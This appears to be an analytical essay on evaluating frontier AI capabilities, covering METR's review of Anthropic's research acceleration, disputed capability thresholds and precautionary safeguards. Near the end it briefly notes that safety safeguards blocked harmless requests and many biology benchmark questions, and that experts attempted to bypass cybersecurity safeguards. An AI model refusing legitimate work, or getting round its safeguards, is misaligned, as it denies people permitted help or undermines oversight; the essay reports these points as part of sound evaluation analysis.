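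Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR had ten working days with it and scores on 212 benchmarks. The model was better than publicly available models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and that the risk was low. It had said in its August risk report that it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated and there were early signs of acceleration. Its internal measures also lag behind events, so Anthropic would struggle to detect a very recent change.

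### How good are the substitutes?

Five kinds of evidence can take the place of a failed test.

| Evidence | Time needed | Main cost | Its reliability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Months | Many participants, some working without the model | How closely the trial matches the real danger |
| Surveys | Usually days | Little beyond experts' time | How well people judge their own work |
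| Trends across models | Little, once scores exist | Running many benchmarks on each model | Which models and benchmarks the trend includes |
| Records of internal use | Little, but some measures lag | Collecting confidential data | The developer's honesty and what the records measure |
| Outside reviews | Weeks to months | Skilled reviewers and extensive access | The reviewers' independence and what they can see |

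A controlled trial can set an upper limit, unlike a test that the model passes, because it compares how well people do with and without the model. Suppose 80 people try a laboratory task with the model and 80 without it, and 20% succeed in each group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +12 percentage points, so the trial rules out a benefit much larger than 12 points. But this limit applies only to that model, those people and the time they had. If the trial takes six months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will have roughly tripled by the end.

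Trials also become harder to run as people come to depend on AI. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, which used models that are now obsolete. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, some programmers declined because they didn't want to work without AI.

Surveys are much faster but less accurate. After the 2025 trial, the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI had roughly tripled their speed, but their median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference matters because people may use AI to finish many tasks that were hardly worth doing.

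Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. Both figures can be right. If staff do 60% of the work four times as fast, but the other 40% is waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one reading of the fourfold estimate, that AI helps the company as much as if its staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, and calls this very unlikely.

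Records of internal use avoid some of these problems because they show what people did. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with this calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the true gain is smaller.

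Trends are easy to calculate but can take months to interpret. Suppose an index that normally rises 12 points a year gains 12 points in six months. It might have jumped six points at once and then returned to its old pace, or it might have risen steadily at twice that pace. Anthropic faced this question with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September it concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had since continued at its old pace. METR reached a different conclusion two months later.

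### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

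The main public evidence was Anthropic's index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

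Unreleased models explain part of the difference between METR's conclusion and Anthropic's. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump at Mythos Preview fits the data for public models, but no longer does once unreleased models are included. METR could place those models on the timeline because Anthropic told it when each became available to most employees. Outsiders who see only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

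METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure. If progress is twice as fast as before, that share means AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. That is just below the doubling Anthropic looks for, and METR's range extends well to either side.

METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that material had been redacted. Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence because the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, especially if fast progress is itself dangerous. But the redactions covered key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed them.

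METR was more independent than Anthropic's own staff, but not fully independent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and computing tokens. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

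### Do threshold decisions rest on impressions?

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of making threshold decisions by feel. In his words, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2. But he objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed its mind, so its method may not catch a dangerous model in time.

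Anthropic has good reasons to use judgement. Its automated tests measure narrow skills under favourable conditions, and they can miss a general improvement that makes research easier or a weakness that appears only in real laboratories. No simple score can capture whether a model has original ideas. But Mowshowitz is right that criteria are missing. Anthropic set marks for notable ability on the RNA test, but passing one didn't change its conclusion about CB-2. Anthropic could still rely on expert judgement but commit in advance to a rule, such as treating the threshold as crossed once teams without specialists produce plans rated 7 out of 10 for feasibility.

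The disagreement is sharper for automated research. Only days after METR's assessment, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to the decision. He quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic's models appear to have already met the "dramatic acceleration" condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

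*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that risk report. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold.

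Part of the disagreement is about what the threshold means. Anthropic's policy requires a dramatic acceleration that probably relates to automation, while the test in its system card is a doubling attributable to AI. METR's central estimates are a twofold acceleration overall and a 1.8-fold acceleration attributable to AI. The first could meet the policy's wording, since AI is the main cause, but the second would narrowly miss the system card's test. These estimates are too uncertain for a rule that depends on the difference between 1.8 and 2 to be reliable.

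### Assuming that the ability is present

Developers can avoid some of these arguments by treating a model as dangerous unless they can show otherwise. Anthropic does this for CB-1, and OpenAI has followed a similar rule. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, which is its threshold for that level. It did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 because it could not rule out High capability.

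This makes sense when the possible harm is much greater than the burden of the safeguards. If there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, the precaution is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than five times the burden it imposes. A biological catastrophe easily meets that condition. But the burden falls partly on people doing legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and similar safeguards on Fable 5 blocked many biology benchmark questions.

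The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, which raises the same problem as testing the model. Experts might fail to get around them only because they didn't try the right method. Anthropic found no critical way around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and describes bypassing them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

A precautionary rule also leaves higher thresholds unresolved. Anthropic assumed that Mythos 5.1 can help people make known weapons, but still had to decide whether the model could help develop new ones. Although it concluded that the model was below CB-2, it restricted access to the model's biology abilities more tightly than it had for weaker models.

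The rule is hardest to apply to automated research. Blocking customers' requests does little when the risk comes from the developer's own use of the model. A developer that assumed its models could dramatically accelerate AI research might have to limit how its staff used them, or slow down while its competitors continued. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 after deciding that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold.
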